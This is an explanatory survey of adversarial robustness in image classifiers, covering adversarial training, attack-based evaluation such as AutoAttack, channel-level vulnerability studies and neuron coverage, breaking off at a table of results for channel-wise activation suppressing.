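# Locating weak points inside image classifiers to improve robustness, and whether the fixes generalise

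## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and how robustness is measured

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, and researchers have known for more than a decade that a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make such a network give the wrong class. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The standard remedy is adversarial training, which generates these examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. It helps a good deal, but its basic form applies the same loss to every image, regardless of where a particular network is weak. Some researchers therefore make targeted fixes. They first look for the weak points (certain channels, classes or stretches of the boundary between classes) and then aim the training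 at them. The reported gains are often a few percentage points, about the size of the error that careless measurement can introduce.

### From pixels to a decision

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels, of which 10,000 serve for testing. A convolutional network processes such an image in layers. In each layer a learned filter, typically a small grid of weights, slides across the input, and at every position the network computes a weighted sum of the values under the filter. The resulting grid of numbers is a channel, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern. A layer has dozens or hundreds of channels, and the filters of the next layer take all of them as input. In ResNet-18, a common small design, the network finally averages each of 512 channels into a single number $a_c$, and a last layer adds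 these numbers up with a separate set of weights for each class $k$:

$$z_k = \sum_c w_{k,c}\,a_c + b_k$$

The score $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, and the network chooses the class with the largest logit. One kind of margin is the logit of the true class minus that of its closest rival, which is positive when the network is right. Because the last layer sums over channels, a change in the gap between two logits splits into one contribution per channel. These contributions let researchers compare how vulnerable the channels are.

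Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, defines an adversarial perturbation as the change $\delta$ that maximises the classifier's loss while the size of $\delta$, in some norm, stays within a limit $\varepsilon$. Training reduces this loss, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. The limit is meant to keep the change too small to notice, but Modas concedes that it is only a proxy because perceptibility is subjective. Under the L-infinity norm, the limit applies to each pixel value separately. The usual limit, or perturbation budget, is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so no colour value may change by more than 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. On ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 classes, it is 4/255.

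That is enough to defeat an undefended network completely. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) set up a public leaderboard of defences, and its CIFAR-10 page includes one undefended network for reference. This network, a WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers, ten times the usual width), classifies 94.78% of the clean test images correctly and 0.0% of the attacked ones.

### Adversarial training

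Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), put adversarial training in the form that nearly everyone now uses, a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its true class, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss. The inner maximum is the attack: for the current weights, find the permitted change that hurts most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, carried out on the images that the attack has produced. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. One step is

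$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t),y))\big)$$

A pixel with original value 100 and a budget of 8 may range from 92 to 108. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to this pixel and keeps only its sign. A positive sign means that a brighter pixel raises the loss. If earlier steps have brought the pixel to 107 and the step size $\alpha$ is 2, a positive sign moves it to 109. That is outside the budget, so the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ sets it back to 108. The attack updates all pixels at once, and PGD-20 repeats this step twenty times. Adversarial training with ten steps inside each training update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

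Two variants of adversarial training are very often used as baselines. One is TRADES (Zhang et al., 2019), which has separate loss terms for accuracy on clean images and stability under attack. Its loss is the cross-entropy on the clean image plus a multiple, often 6, of the divergence between the network's output probabilities on the clean and attacked images. Raising the multiple makes the outputs more stable but lowers clean accuracy.

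MART, by Wang and colleagues (2020), keeps a similar stability term but weights it by one minus the probability that the network gives the true class on the clean image, so images that the network gets wrong or only just gets right count for more. It also replaces the cross-entropy on attacked images with a loss that pushes down the strongest wrong class. Because it weights some images more than others, MART is already a mild form of targeting, and plain adversarial training alone is a weak baseline for a targeted fix. On RobustBench, plain adversarial training scores 44.04%, TRADES 53.08% and MART 56.29%, but these scores are not directly comparable because the MART network had additional training images from outside CIFAR-10.

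### Why the same network can get different scores

Robust accuracy is measured under a specific attack, and it is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack, because an image that withstood one attack may fall to a better one. Croce and colleagues tested one robust network on fifty CIFAR-10 images. A simple PGD attack leaves 58% of them correctly classified. An improved PGD that adjusts its own step size leaves 54%, and a further run with a different loss lowers the figure to 52%. Each image counts for two percentage points, so the exact differences mean little, but larger samples also show accuracy falling under stronger attacks.

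*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for four robust ImageNet networks under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, on the same 1,000 images. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers the score from 46.5% to 42.2% for a ResNet-101, but only from 63.9% to 62.3% for Swin-L, a large transformer. Because the drop varies by network, PGD results cannot be corrected by subtracting a constant. The gap between these two networks grows by 2.7 points under AutoAttack, which may well be more than the improvement reported for a targeted fix.

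AutoAttack, the test behind the RobustBench scores, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. The first two are self-adjusting versions of PGD with different losses. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches and keeps the changes that lower the margin. Users set no parameters, so they cannot weaken the test by choosing a bad step size.

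AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, Square Attack, because of gradient masking. If a defence contains a step function, a random element or a saturated output, the gradient that PGD relies on may be zero or meaningless, and PGD can then miss adversarial examples that exist nearby. RobustBench therefore admits only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, no randomness in the forward pass and no internal optimisation loop. These rules don't exclude every defence whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates. One listed defence, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, has a robust accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% when the attacker restarts Square Attack thirty times.

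An adaptive attack goes further, because its designer knows the defence and builds the attack around it. Some defences on the leaderboards have been attacked this way, which matters when reading about small gains. MeanSparse, an add-on for networks that are already robust, inserts an operator before the activation functions to flatten small variations of a feature around its mean. The attackers replaced that operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. In another case, the defenders added a block that solves a differential equation, and the attackers generated adversarial examples on the network without the block, then used them against the full network.

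| Defence | Network without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential-equation block, WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

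The CIFAR-100 row comes from the corresponding RobustBench page. In every row the defence appears to gain between one and five points under AutoAttack but ends slightly below the network it was meant to improve. AutoAttack alone is therefore a fair test for a network with changed weights and an ordinary architecture, but a weak one for a network with a new module.

Rice, Wong and Kolter, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images usually peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then declines while the loss on the training images keeps falling. This is called robust overfitting, and it can leave robust accuracy several points lower at the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) than at the best one. It can also unintentionally inflate the reported benefit of a new method. Almost any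 additional loss term reduces overfitting, so a new method may beat its baseline by several points at the last checkpoint but by almost nothing at the best one. In that case, stopping the baseline's training early would have worked about as well. A careful study reports robust accuracy at both checkpoints and selects the best one using images outside the test set.

The measured robustness of the same paper's network also depends on the attack. The paper reports 58% robust accuracy, while AutoAttack gives 53.42%, according to the RobustBench entry reproduced on the package's PyPI page.

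Measurements of robust accuracy also have sampling error. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is half a percentage point. For a single CIFAR-10 class, with 1,000 test images, it is about one and a half percentage points, so worst-class robust accuracy is much noisier than average robust accuracy. Comparing two networks on the same images removes part of this noise, but not the variation between training runs, which only repeated training can show.

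### What the best networks reach

An April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has 98 defended networks, the best of which reaches 73.71% robust accuracy. That network is a WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024), trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The other entries above 70% also rely heavily on generated images, using 50 million or more.

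The scores give a rough estimate of how much network size and additional images each help. With a million generated images and a single published recipe, a small PreActResNet-18 reaches 56.66%, a WideResNet-28-10 60.73% and a WideResNet-70-16 64.20%. A still deeper network adds less than half a point. The WideResNet-70-16 scores 57.14% without additional images, 64.20% with a million and 70.69% with 50 million from a better generator, although the recipes also differ. The best entry with neither generated nor outside images reaches 58.09%, which is the fairer ceiling for a targeted fix trained on the original 50,000 images.

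More compute alone will probably not close the rest of the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws that predict robust accuracy from model size and the amount and quality of data, and their curves level off near 90% even with unlimited compute. They also found that earlier leading methods had used more compute than their level of robustness required.

Two versions of Swin-L lead RobustBench's own ImageNet list, at 59.68% and 59.56%. The first was trained with MIMIR, which adds a pre-training stage in which the network reconstructs masked images. Liu and colleagues (2023) report the second in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* and attribute its score to their choice of training settings. A ResNet-50 in the same list reaches 34.96%, so architecture and training recipe together account for about 25 points. Additional data plays little part, since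 Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that 29 of the 30 listed ImageNet networks used none.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang et al., 2024) claims a result outside the list, 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network of about a billion parameters trained on roughly a billion images. Bunzel gives 75.28% and 62.12% as the records on the two datasets, which are MeanSparse's AutoAttack scores from before the adaptive attacks.

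Robustness also comes with lower accuracy on clean images. Across the CIFAR-10 entries, Bunzel finds that clean accuracy is on average 7.59 points lower than in ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. A targeted fix that gains two points under attack but loses three on clean images may only have moved along this trade-off.

### Locate, change, attack again

Studies of targeted fixes follow the same procedure. The researcher locates a weak point in a trained network, such as the channels whose values shift most under attack. They then change the training, or sometimes the weights directly, to strengthen that point, and run a fresh attack on the changed network. An evaluation most easily goes wrong at this last step, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

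Suppose a network scores an image's true class 1.0 higher than a rival class. This gap is the image's margin. An attack reduces the margin by 0.9 through one channel and by 0.2 through each of four others, a total of 1.7, so the network misclassifies the image. A researcher then removes the first channel. In a real network this would also change the original margin, but assume it stays at 1.0. The same perturbation now reduces the margin by only 0.8, and the network classifies the image correctly. This suggests that the channel caused the error and that removing it works as a fix.

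But the old perturbation was optimised against the old network, and it used much of its pixel budget to excite a channel that has since been removed. If the attacker optimises again and gets 0.3 through each of the four remaining channels, the total is 1.2 and the network misclassifies the image. The fix would have worked only if the new attack had got less than 0.25 through each. Removing the channel did weaken the attack, from 1.7 to 1.2, so the diagnosis was not wrong, but the fix was not enough to protect this image. Replaying stored adversarial examples would not have revealed that.

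### Three senses of "generalise"

The claim that a fix generalises can mean quite different things. The narrowest version is that the gain measured under PGD-20 holds under stronger attacks on the same network, such as AutoAttack or an attack built for the defence. A fix that fails this test has not made the network more robust, whatever other results are reported.

A different claim is that the fix also improves robustness on classes and images it did not target, or at least does not reduce it. Suppose a method raises robust accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class by 8 points but lowers it on each of the other nine by 1 point. Average robust accuracy then falls by 0.1 points. Whether that is progress depends on what the classifier is for, but a reader needs both the worst-class and average figures to judge.

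The broadest claim is that a fix generalises to other perturbations, datasets and architectures, and even ordinary adversarial training has a mixed record on this. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three L-infinity-robust networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. They also report, however, that adversarial training helps on average across all types of corruption. Design choices can also matter. Singh, Croce and Hein found that replacing the first layer of ImageNet networks with a small stack of convolutions improved robustness to L1 and L2 attacks not included in training.

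Targeted fixes are also complicated to transfer between networks, because a given channel, such as channel 217, has no fixed counterpart in another network, even one of the same design trained from a different random start. The procedure for finding weak channels can carry over, but it has to be repeated for each new network.

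## Experiments and correlation studies on trained networks: do internal measures find real weak points?

Researchers can check whether a weak point is real before they retrain a network to strengthen it. The most direct way is to intervene on the trained network by changing a few of its internal channels, then see whether its decision changes. An easier way is to compute a score, for each channel or for a whole set of test images, and see whether it correlates with vulnerability. Interventions give better evidence about causes, but the main intervention experiment covers three networks, while one of the correlation studies covers a hundred.

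### Swapping attacked channels into a clean image

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, introduced a method they call Adversarial Intervention. They cut a trained convolutional network in two at one layer. The first part, $g_A$, turns an image into that layer's channels, and the second part, $g_B$, turns the channels into logits. The experiment then has four steps:

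1. Run a clean image $x$ through the network and keep the layer's channels, $h = g_A(x)$.
2. Attack the network to obtain an adversarial example $x'$, and keep its channels, $h' = g_A(x')$.
3. Choose a set of channels $\Phi$ and copy their attacked versions into the clean features. With a mask $m$ that is 0 for the channels in $\Phi$ and 1 for all others, the mixture is $h^\Phi = m \cdot h + (1-m) \cdot h'$.
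4. Run the rest of the network on the mixture and compare the result with that for the clean image.

Two averages over the test images summarise the damage:

$$\mathrm{AEL}_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g_B(h)-g_B(h^\Phi)\rVert_2\big] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{AEA}_\Phi = 1-\Pr\big[\hat y^{\,\Phi} = y\big]$$

The average effect on logits (AEL) is how far the logits move. The average effect on accuracy (AEA) is the share of images whose predicted class $\hat y^{\,\Phi}$ is now wrong. Coppola and Lee use only test images that the network originally classified correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%. To score a single channel, they average over every set of the given size that contains it.

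Coppola and Lee's main experiment used a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, whose first layer has 16 channels. The attack was Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting PGD in AutoAttack, with the usual budget of 8/255. The full attack reduces the network's accuracy to 0%. Swapping a single channel lowered accuracy by at most 19%. They then tested all 560 possible sets of three channels. The worst set lowered accuracy by 98%, while most of the others had little effect. The network can therefore fail on almost every image even when 13 of its 16 first-layer channels are exactly as the clean image produced them. The channels that did the most damage in sets of three also did the most damage alone.

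The effect was weaker in the other two networks. In an EfficientNetV2 trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, taking certain sets of four channels out of 32 from the attacked image lowered accuracy by more than 50%. In a small network that only distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, serious damage began only when nearly half of the 16 first-layer channels came from the attacked image. The experiment used one network per dataset, so it can't show how much the results vary between training runs.

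Coppola and Lee then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with two other attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that causes an error, and HopSkipJump uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. The channel combinations that moved the logits most under Auto-PGD also moved them most under these attacks. However, accuracy collapsed only when nearly all the channels came from the attacked image.

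Coppola and Lee conclude that the two attacks spread their effect over more channels. Another possible explanation is that an attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change stops just past the decision boundary, so leaving out almost any part of that change may bring the image back to its true class. Auto-PGD uses its whole budget and goes further past the boundary. Either way, the claim that different attacks share the same weak channels holds for movement in the logits but not for actual errors. The AEL also ignores direction, so a channel that raised every logit by the same amount would have a high AEL but never change a decision.

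Channels whose filters had a larger L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) tended to rank as more vulnerable, and Coppola and Lee suggest that larger weights amplify the noise in the image. Their plots make the evidence look larger than it is, because the layer has only 16 filters but each channel appears 15 times, once for every number of swapped channels from 1 to 15. The explanation is also doubtful for a standard ResNet-20, where batch normalisation follows the first convolution and rescales each channel to a common spread, so it would cancel the effect of doubling a filter's weights. The norm may instead reflect another property of these filters.

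The intervention shows that corrupting a few channels is enough to cause errors, but it is less clear that the attack needs those channels. One could test this by restoring the three worst channels to their clean values while the network processes each attacked image, then counting how many images it classifies correctly again. The ResNet-20 runs already contain this test, because swapping the other 13 channels produces the same mixture, but the paper reports the damage rather than the number of images rescued. Some mixtures may also combine features in ways that no real image could produce.

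Neither version of the test shows what a new attack would do once a defender had protected the weak channels, and Coppola and Lee did not test a defence. They studied only the first layers of networks with ordinary training. Adversarial training changes the filters, so the weak channels of an undefended network may not be the ones that matter in a robust one.

### Channels that move and channels that cause the error

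Most measures of channel vulnerability don't involve an intervention. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, simply record how much each channel's output changes under attack. They call a whole channel a neuron and define its sensitivity as

$$\sigma_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{d_m}\,\lVert F_m(x_i)-F_m(x_i')\rVert_1$$

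where $F_m(x)$ is the output of channel $m$, $d_m$ the number of values in it and $N$ the number of image pairs. Once the adversarial examples exist, two runs per image give the score for every channel in the network, whereas testing 560 triples takes 560 partial runs per image. Similar comparisons of clean and attacked activations motivated the training methods that suppress channels.

A channel's activation can change a lot without contributing to the error. In the last layer, a shift of $\Delta a_c$ in channel $c$ changes the gap between the true class and a rival by $(w_{\text{true},c} - w_{\text{rival},c})\,\Delta a_c$. Suppose an attack shifts channel A by 2.0, and A has a weight of 0.5 for both classes. Both logits rise by 1.0 and the gap stays the same. Channel B shifts by only 0.3, but its weight is −2 for the true class and +2 for the rival, so the gap shrinks by 1.2. A ranking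 by sensitivity would put A far above B, although B causes the error. No simple formula like this applies in earlier layers, because a channel's effect depends on all the later layers, so researchers have to intervene on the channel to measure its effect.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether sensitive channels are also important ones. They attacked a VGG-16 (a plain convolutional network) on CIFAR-10 so that it would predict a chosen wrong class. They scored the importance of each channel just before the last layer by multiplying its output on the attacked image by its weight for the wrong class. The rank correlation between this score and sensitivity ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across the ten classes and averaged 0.43. More than half of 200 ImageNet classes had a correlation above 0.40.

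The relationship is real but moderate, and many sensitive channels are unimportant by this measure. The importance score also has a problem, because it counts everything a channel adds to the wrong class, including what it already added on the clean image, and it leaves out the true class.

Their second comparison is harder to interpret. They measured how similar the ordered lists of the 20 most sensitive and the 20 most important channels were, and the average was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. But under the paper's formula, two lists of equal length with nothing in common score 0.5. The lowest score reported for a class is 0.46, which that formula cannot produce, so the actual calculation probably differed.

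Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of channels by a factor below 1 and, in a control network, did the same to an equal number of other channels chosen at random. At a factor of 0.95, both networks had similar clean accuracy, but the one with weakened sensitive channels was more robust. At about 0.7, that network could no longer classify clean images, while the control network still worked. Sensitive channels evidently matter for robustness, but they also carry much of the information the network needs for ordinary classification, so a defender can't simply switch them off.

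*One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) uses "sensitivity" for a quantity closer to a causal effect. It defines a neuron's sensitivity through the smallest change to that neuron's output that makes the network misclassify the image. The smaller this change, the more the decision depends on the neuron. In the example above, no change to channel A would cause an error, because it never affects the gap, while a modest change to channel B would. This definition has the opposite limitation, because it doesn't cover whether any permitted change to the pixels can change the neuron's output by that much. An attacker can use a neuron as a weak point only if a small change to its output causes an error and a permitted change to the pixels can produce it.

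Sensitivity scores can still be useful for choosing what to train. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training that keeps the selected channels' outputs similar on clean and attacked images. They applied it to the later layers of the VGG-16 and compared different selections:

| Channels with the penalty | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | NAttack, without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
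| None (adversarial training only) | 85.1% | 37.4% | 42.6% |
| Most sensitive 10% | 86.0% | 39.6% | 44.5% |
| All | 85.2% | 37.9% | 43.4% |
| Random 10% | 83.5% | 35.5% | 43.3% |

The gain over adversarial training is 2.2 points under PGD, but the 1.7-point gain over penalising every channel is a better estimate of what the diagnosis adds. Penalising randomly selected channels did worse under PGD than no penalty, which suggests that the choice of channels matters. The gain also appears under NAttack, so it probably does not come from gradient masking alone. But the baseline is low, partly because half of its training images were clean, and only the random selection was run more than once. The comparison does not include AutoAttack, which did not exist when the paper first appeared.

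### Neuron coverage

Software engineers approached the problem from another side. When they test a program, they measure how many of its lines the tests have run, because a fault in a line that never runs stays hidden. Line coverage says little about a neural network, whose code runs in much the same way for every image. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test image raises its output above a threshold $t$:

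$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{\big|\{\,n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}\big|}{|N|}$$

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with six neurons whose outputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Four of the neurons exceed a threshold of 0, so coverage is 67%, but at a threshold of 0.75 only one does, so coverage is 17%. Coverage therefore depends heavily on the threshold the tester chooses.

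*DeepXplore* reports that the 10,000 MNIST test images activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks for handwritten digits. If inactive neurons are like untested code, a standard test set leaves a good deal of each network untested. To address this, DeepXplore introduced a search algorithm that, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it, alters images to make several networks for the same task disagree while also activating more neurons. Developers can then add these images to the training data in the hope that the retrained network will be more robust.

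Finer measures soon followed. Some divide each neuron's normal range into sections and count how many the tests reach. Others count outputs beyond the range seen in training or track the most active neurons in each layer. The idea is still in use, and *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) justifies it with the same comparison to program code.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that adversarial examples exist throughout the space that these measures divide up, so finding one does not require reaching a new region. It attributes the faults that coverage tools find mainly to the part of the search that looks for errors. Second, a programmer can correct the line that caused a fault, but a developer who finds an adversarial example can only retrain the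 network, which may change its behaviour everywhere.

### Does coverage go with robustness?

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the two are correlated in 100 networks. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, then retrained each one three times, each time adding to the training data the adversarial examples that a different attack method had produced against it. They computed 25 measures, eight of them for coverage, and used the Lipschitz constant and the CLEVER score for robustness. The Lipschitz constant, calculated from the weights, limits how fast the outputs can change with the input. The CLEVER score estimates the smallest perturbation that could change the decision.

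Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score (Kendall's tau between −0.16 and −0.29) and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. A tau of −0.29 means that the network with higher coverage had the worse CLEVER score in roughly 65% of pairs, against 50% if the two measures were unrelated. One of the finer measures had a weak positive correlation with CLEVER on CIFAR-10.

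The most direct evidence on repair comes from comparing each network before and after retraining. Larger increases in coverage did not correlate with larger increases in robustness for any measure, and for one measure on CIFAR-10 they correlated with smaller ones. Dong and colleagues also found that some correlations changed sign in the GoogLeNet family, which has wider layers, so a pattern found in one architecture may not hold in another.

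This result, from 100 networks, is good evidence that coverage is a poor general predictor of robustness. It is weaker evidence that coverage is useless for a given network, because differences in size and architecture can affect both coverage and the robustness scores. The scores are also estimates rather than measurements of accuracy under attack, and the CLEVER estimate for the GoogLeNets used only 50 images. Retraining used stored adversarial examples instead of fresh ones, so the networks probably differed little in real robustness, which would make any correlation harder to detect.

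Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising coverage helps find errors. They modified two attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, by adding a term that rewards more even activity across a layer's neurons, which pushes inactive neurons above the threshold. By varying this term's weight, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car. They correlated coverage with the attack's success rate for each combination of network, attack and threshold. Only 2 of the 64 combinations had a strong positive correlation, and 33 had a negative one.

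The average success rate fell from 65% without the coverage term to 53% at its lowest weight and 35% at its highest. Some of this fall is expected, because adding a second objective makes an attack less effective at the first. The experiment therefore shows that coverage is a bad target for an attack, but not that a test set that happens to have high coverage is a bad one. The correlation between coverage and success also varied between networks. It was moderately positive for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, between 0.5 and 0.6 at the two middle thresholds, but −0.52 for a small MNIST network under PGD.

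Raising coverage also had side effects. In 44 of 64 comparisons, higher coverage was associated with less natural images. It also biased the errors towards certain classes. The modified attack started from 30 images of each digit, but the network labelled 45% of the resulting images as an 8, a digit that activates many neurons even without an attack. Retraining on such images would mostly teach the network about one kind of mistake. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation, but they do not call coverage useless.

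Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared retraining based on coverage with adversarial training. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found that network quality did not rise with coverage and that DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool, was less effective than PGD. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reports earlier experiments on natural images, in which the number of misclassified images in a test set did not correlate with the set's coverage.

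### Replies to the critics

One reply is that coverage counts the wrong neurons. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) estimate how important the parts of each layer are to the network's decisions, then use the important ones to judge how varied a test set is. This answers the objection that activating a neuron means little if nothing depends on it. But the method measures the variety of the test set, and whether that is linked to the network's robustness still has to be tested separately.

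Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, accept the criticism and replace coverage altogether. Like adversarial training, their method favours images close to the highest loss within the budget. For an altered image $x^t$ made from an original $x_0$, their first-order loss (FOL) under the L-infinity norm is

$$c(x^t) = \varepsilon\,\lVert g \rVert_1 - \langle x^t - x_0,\; g\rangle$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $x^t$. The first term is the most that a permitted change from $x_0$ could raise the loss if the gradient stayed constant, and the second is the part that the current change already achieves. A value of zero means that, as far as the gradient can tell, the loss has no room left to rise. For L2 budgets, Wang and colleagues use only $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$. Their derivation drops the second term, so this version measures the size of the gradient and can stay large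 even where the attack has reached its limit.

RobOT selects images from both ends of the FOL range, or evenly across it, and retrains the network on them. It can also generate such images directly with a search. Wang and colleagues compared this search with ADAPT, a tool guided by coverage, on four datasets. After 20 minutes of searching and a round of retraining, robustness rose by an average of 51.1 points with RobOT and 34.2 points with ADAPT, although ADAPT had produced more images. On CIFAR-10 the gains were 27.4 and 20.5 points.

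These gains are far larger than those of most targeted fixes, but they come from a much easier test. Wang and colleagues prepared one set of adversarial examples for each dataset, half from PGD and half from a single-step attack, and measured accuracy on that set rather than attacking each retrained network afresh. On CIFAR-10, the single-step attack changed each pixel value by at most 0.01, about a third of the usual budget. In a related experiment, retraining lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 90.39% to 90.13%, whereas in Bunzel's comparison robustness came with an average loss of more than seven points. The comparison with ADAPT is fair in that both tools faced the same test, but the absolute gains are weak evidence of robust accuracy.

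One of their results supports the coverage tools a little. Networks retrained on examples from ordinary attacks did noticeably worse on images from DeepXplore, ADAPT and a third coverage tool, DLFuzz. On CIFAR-10 they classified only about 9% to 25% of those images correctly, depending on the tool and on how the training images were selected. The coverage tools had therefore found errors that training on PGD examples did not prevent. But coverage may not have led them to those errors, because the tools also search for errors directly and alter images in different ways. Testing this would require running each tool with and without its coverage term and comparing the networks retrained on the results.

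Low FOL values do not prove that a network is robust either. Wang and colleagues found that adversarial examples had lower FOL values on more robust networks, but they compared only three networks per dataset, all from the same retraining procedure. A network with gradient masking would also have low values, because its gradients are close to zero. FOL is also measured per image rather than per channel, so it can help a developer choose which images to train on but does not identify a part of the network to repair.

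## Training experiments that suppress or repair vulnerable channels

The channel-swapping experiments suggest that a few channels can make a network fail. One response is to train a network that depends on them less, as in adversarial neural pruning, which Madaan, Shin and Hwang introduced in 2020. This method scores latent features (values inside the network) by how much attacks change them and uses a Bayesian method to prune the vulnerable ones. The score is close to neuron sensitivity and shares its main weakness, which is that a feature can change a lot without contributing to the error.

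Three later methods keep the channels and adjust their values separately for each image. Each method adds a small module to the network for this, and an attacker can target both the module and the network's final output.

### Suppressing the channels a class does not need

Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, first compared how clean and attacked images activate the 512 channels just before the last layer of a ResNet-18. They averaged each channel over the image and counted it as active if the average exceeded 1% of the largest value. Clean images of a given CIFAR-10 class nearly always activated some channels and hardly ever activated others. In a network with ordinary training, PGD-20 examples activated the channels much more uniformly, as rarely used channels became active and heavily used ones were active less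 often. Adversarial training brought the two patterns closer, but roughly 150 rarely used channels still responded to attacked images.

Bai and colleagues call these channels redundant, but a channel that one class rarely uses may be essential to another. Their method, Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS), therefore rescales the channels according to the class. The module averages each channel $f_k$ to a single number and passes these numbers to a small linear classifier of its own, which has a weight $M_{k,c}$ for every channel $k$ and class $c$. The same weights serve as importance scores:

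$$\tilde f_k = M_{k,y}\, f_k \;\;\text{(training)} \qquad\qquad \tilde f_k = M_{k,\hat y}\, f_k \;\;\text{(testing)}$$

During training, the module uses the weights of the true class $y$. At test time the true class is unknown, so the module uses the weights of the class $\hat y$ that its own classifier predicts. The later layers receive only the rescaled channels. Suppose a channel has a weight of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog". If the module misclassifies a cat as a dog, it almost erases a channel that the later layers need to recognise the cat.

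The training loss adds the module's own error to the network's. With $S$ modules in the network and an adversarial example $x'$, it is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(p(x'),y\big) + \frac{\beta}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(\hat p_s(x'),y\big)$$

where $p$ is the network's final prediction, $\hat p_s$ is the prediction of module $s$, and $\beta$ sets how much the modules count. PGD generates the training examples on this combined loss.

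Bai and colleagues report the following accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the last checkpoint. They used the combined loss for the PGD-20 and Carlini-Wagner attacks.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Carlini-Wagner | NAttack, without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.27% | 46.50% | 48.97% | 45.05% |
| The same with CAS | 86.79% | 48.88% | 53.33% | 83.32% |
| TRADES | 83.50% | 52.80% | 50.90% | 49.25% |
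| TRADES with CAS | 85.83% | 55.99% | 67.17% | 79.42% |

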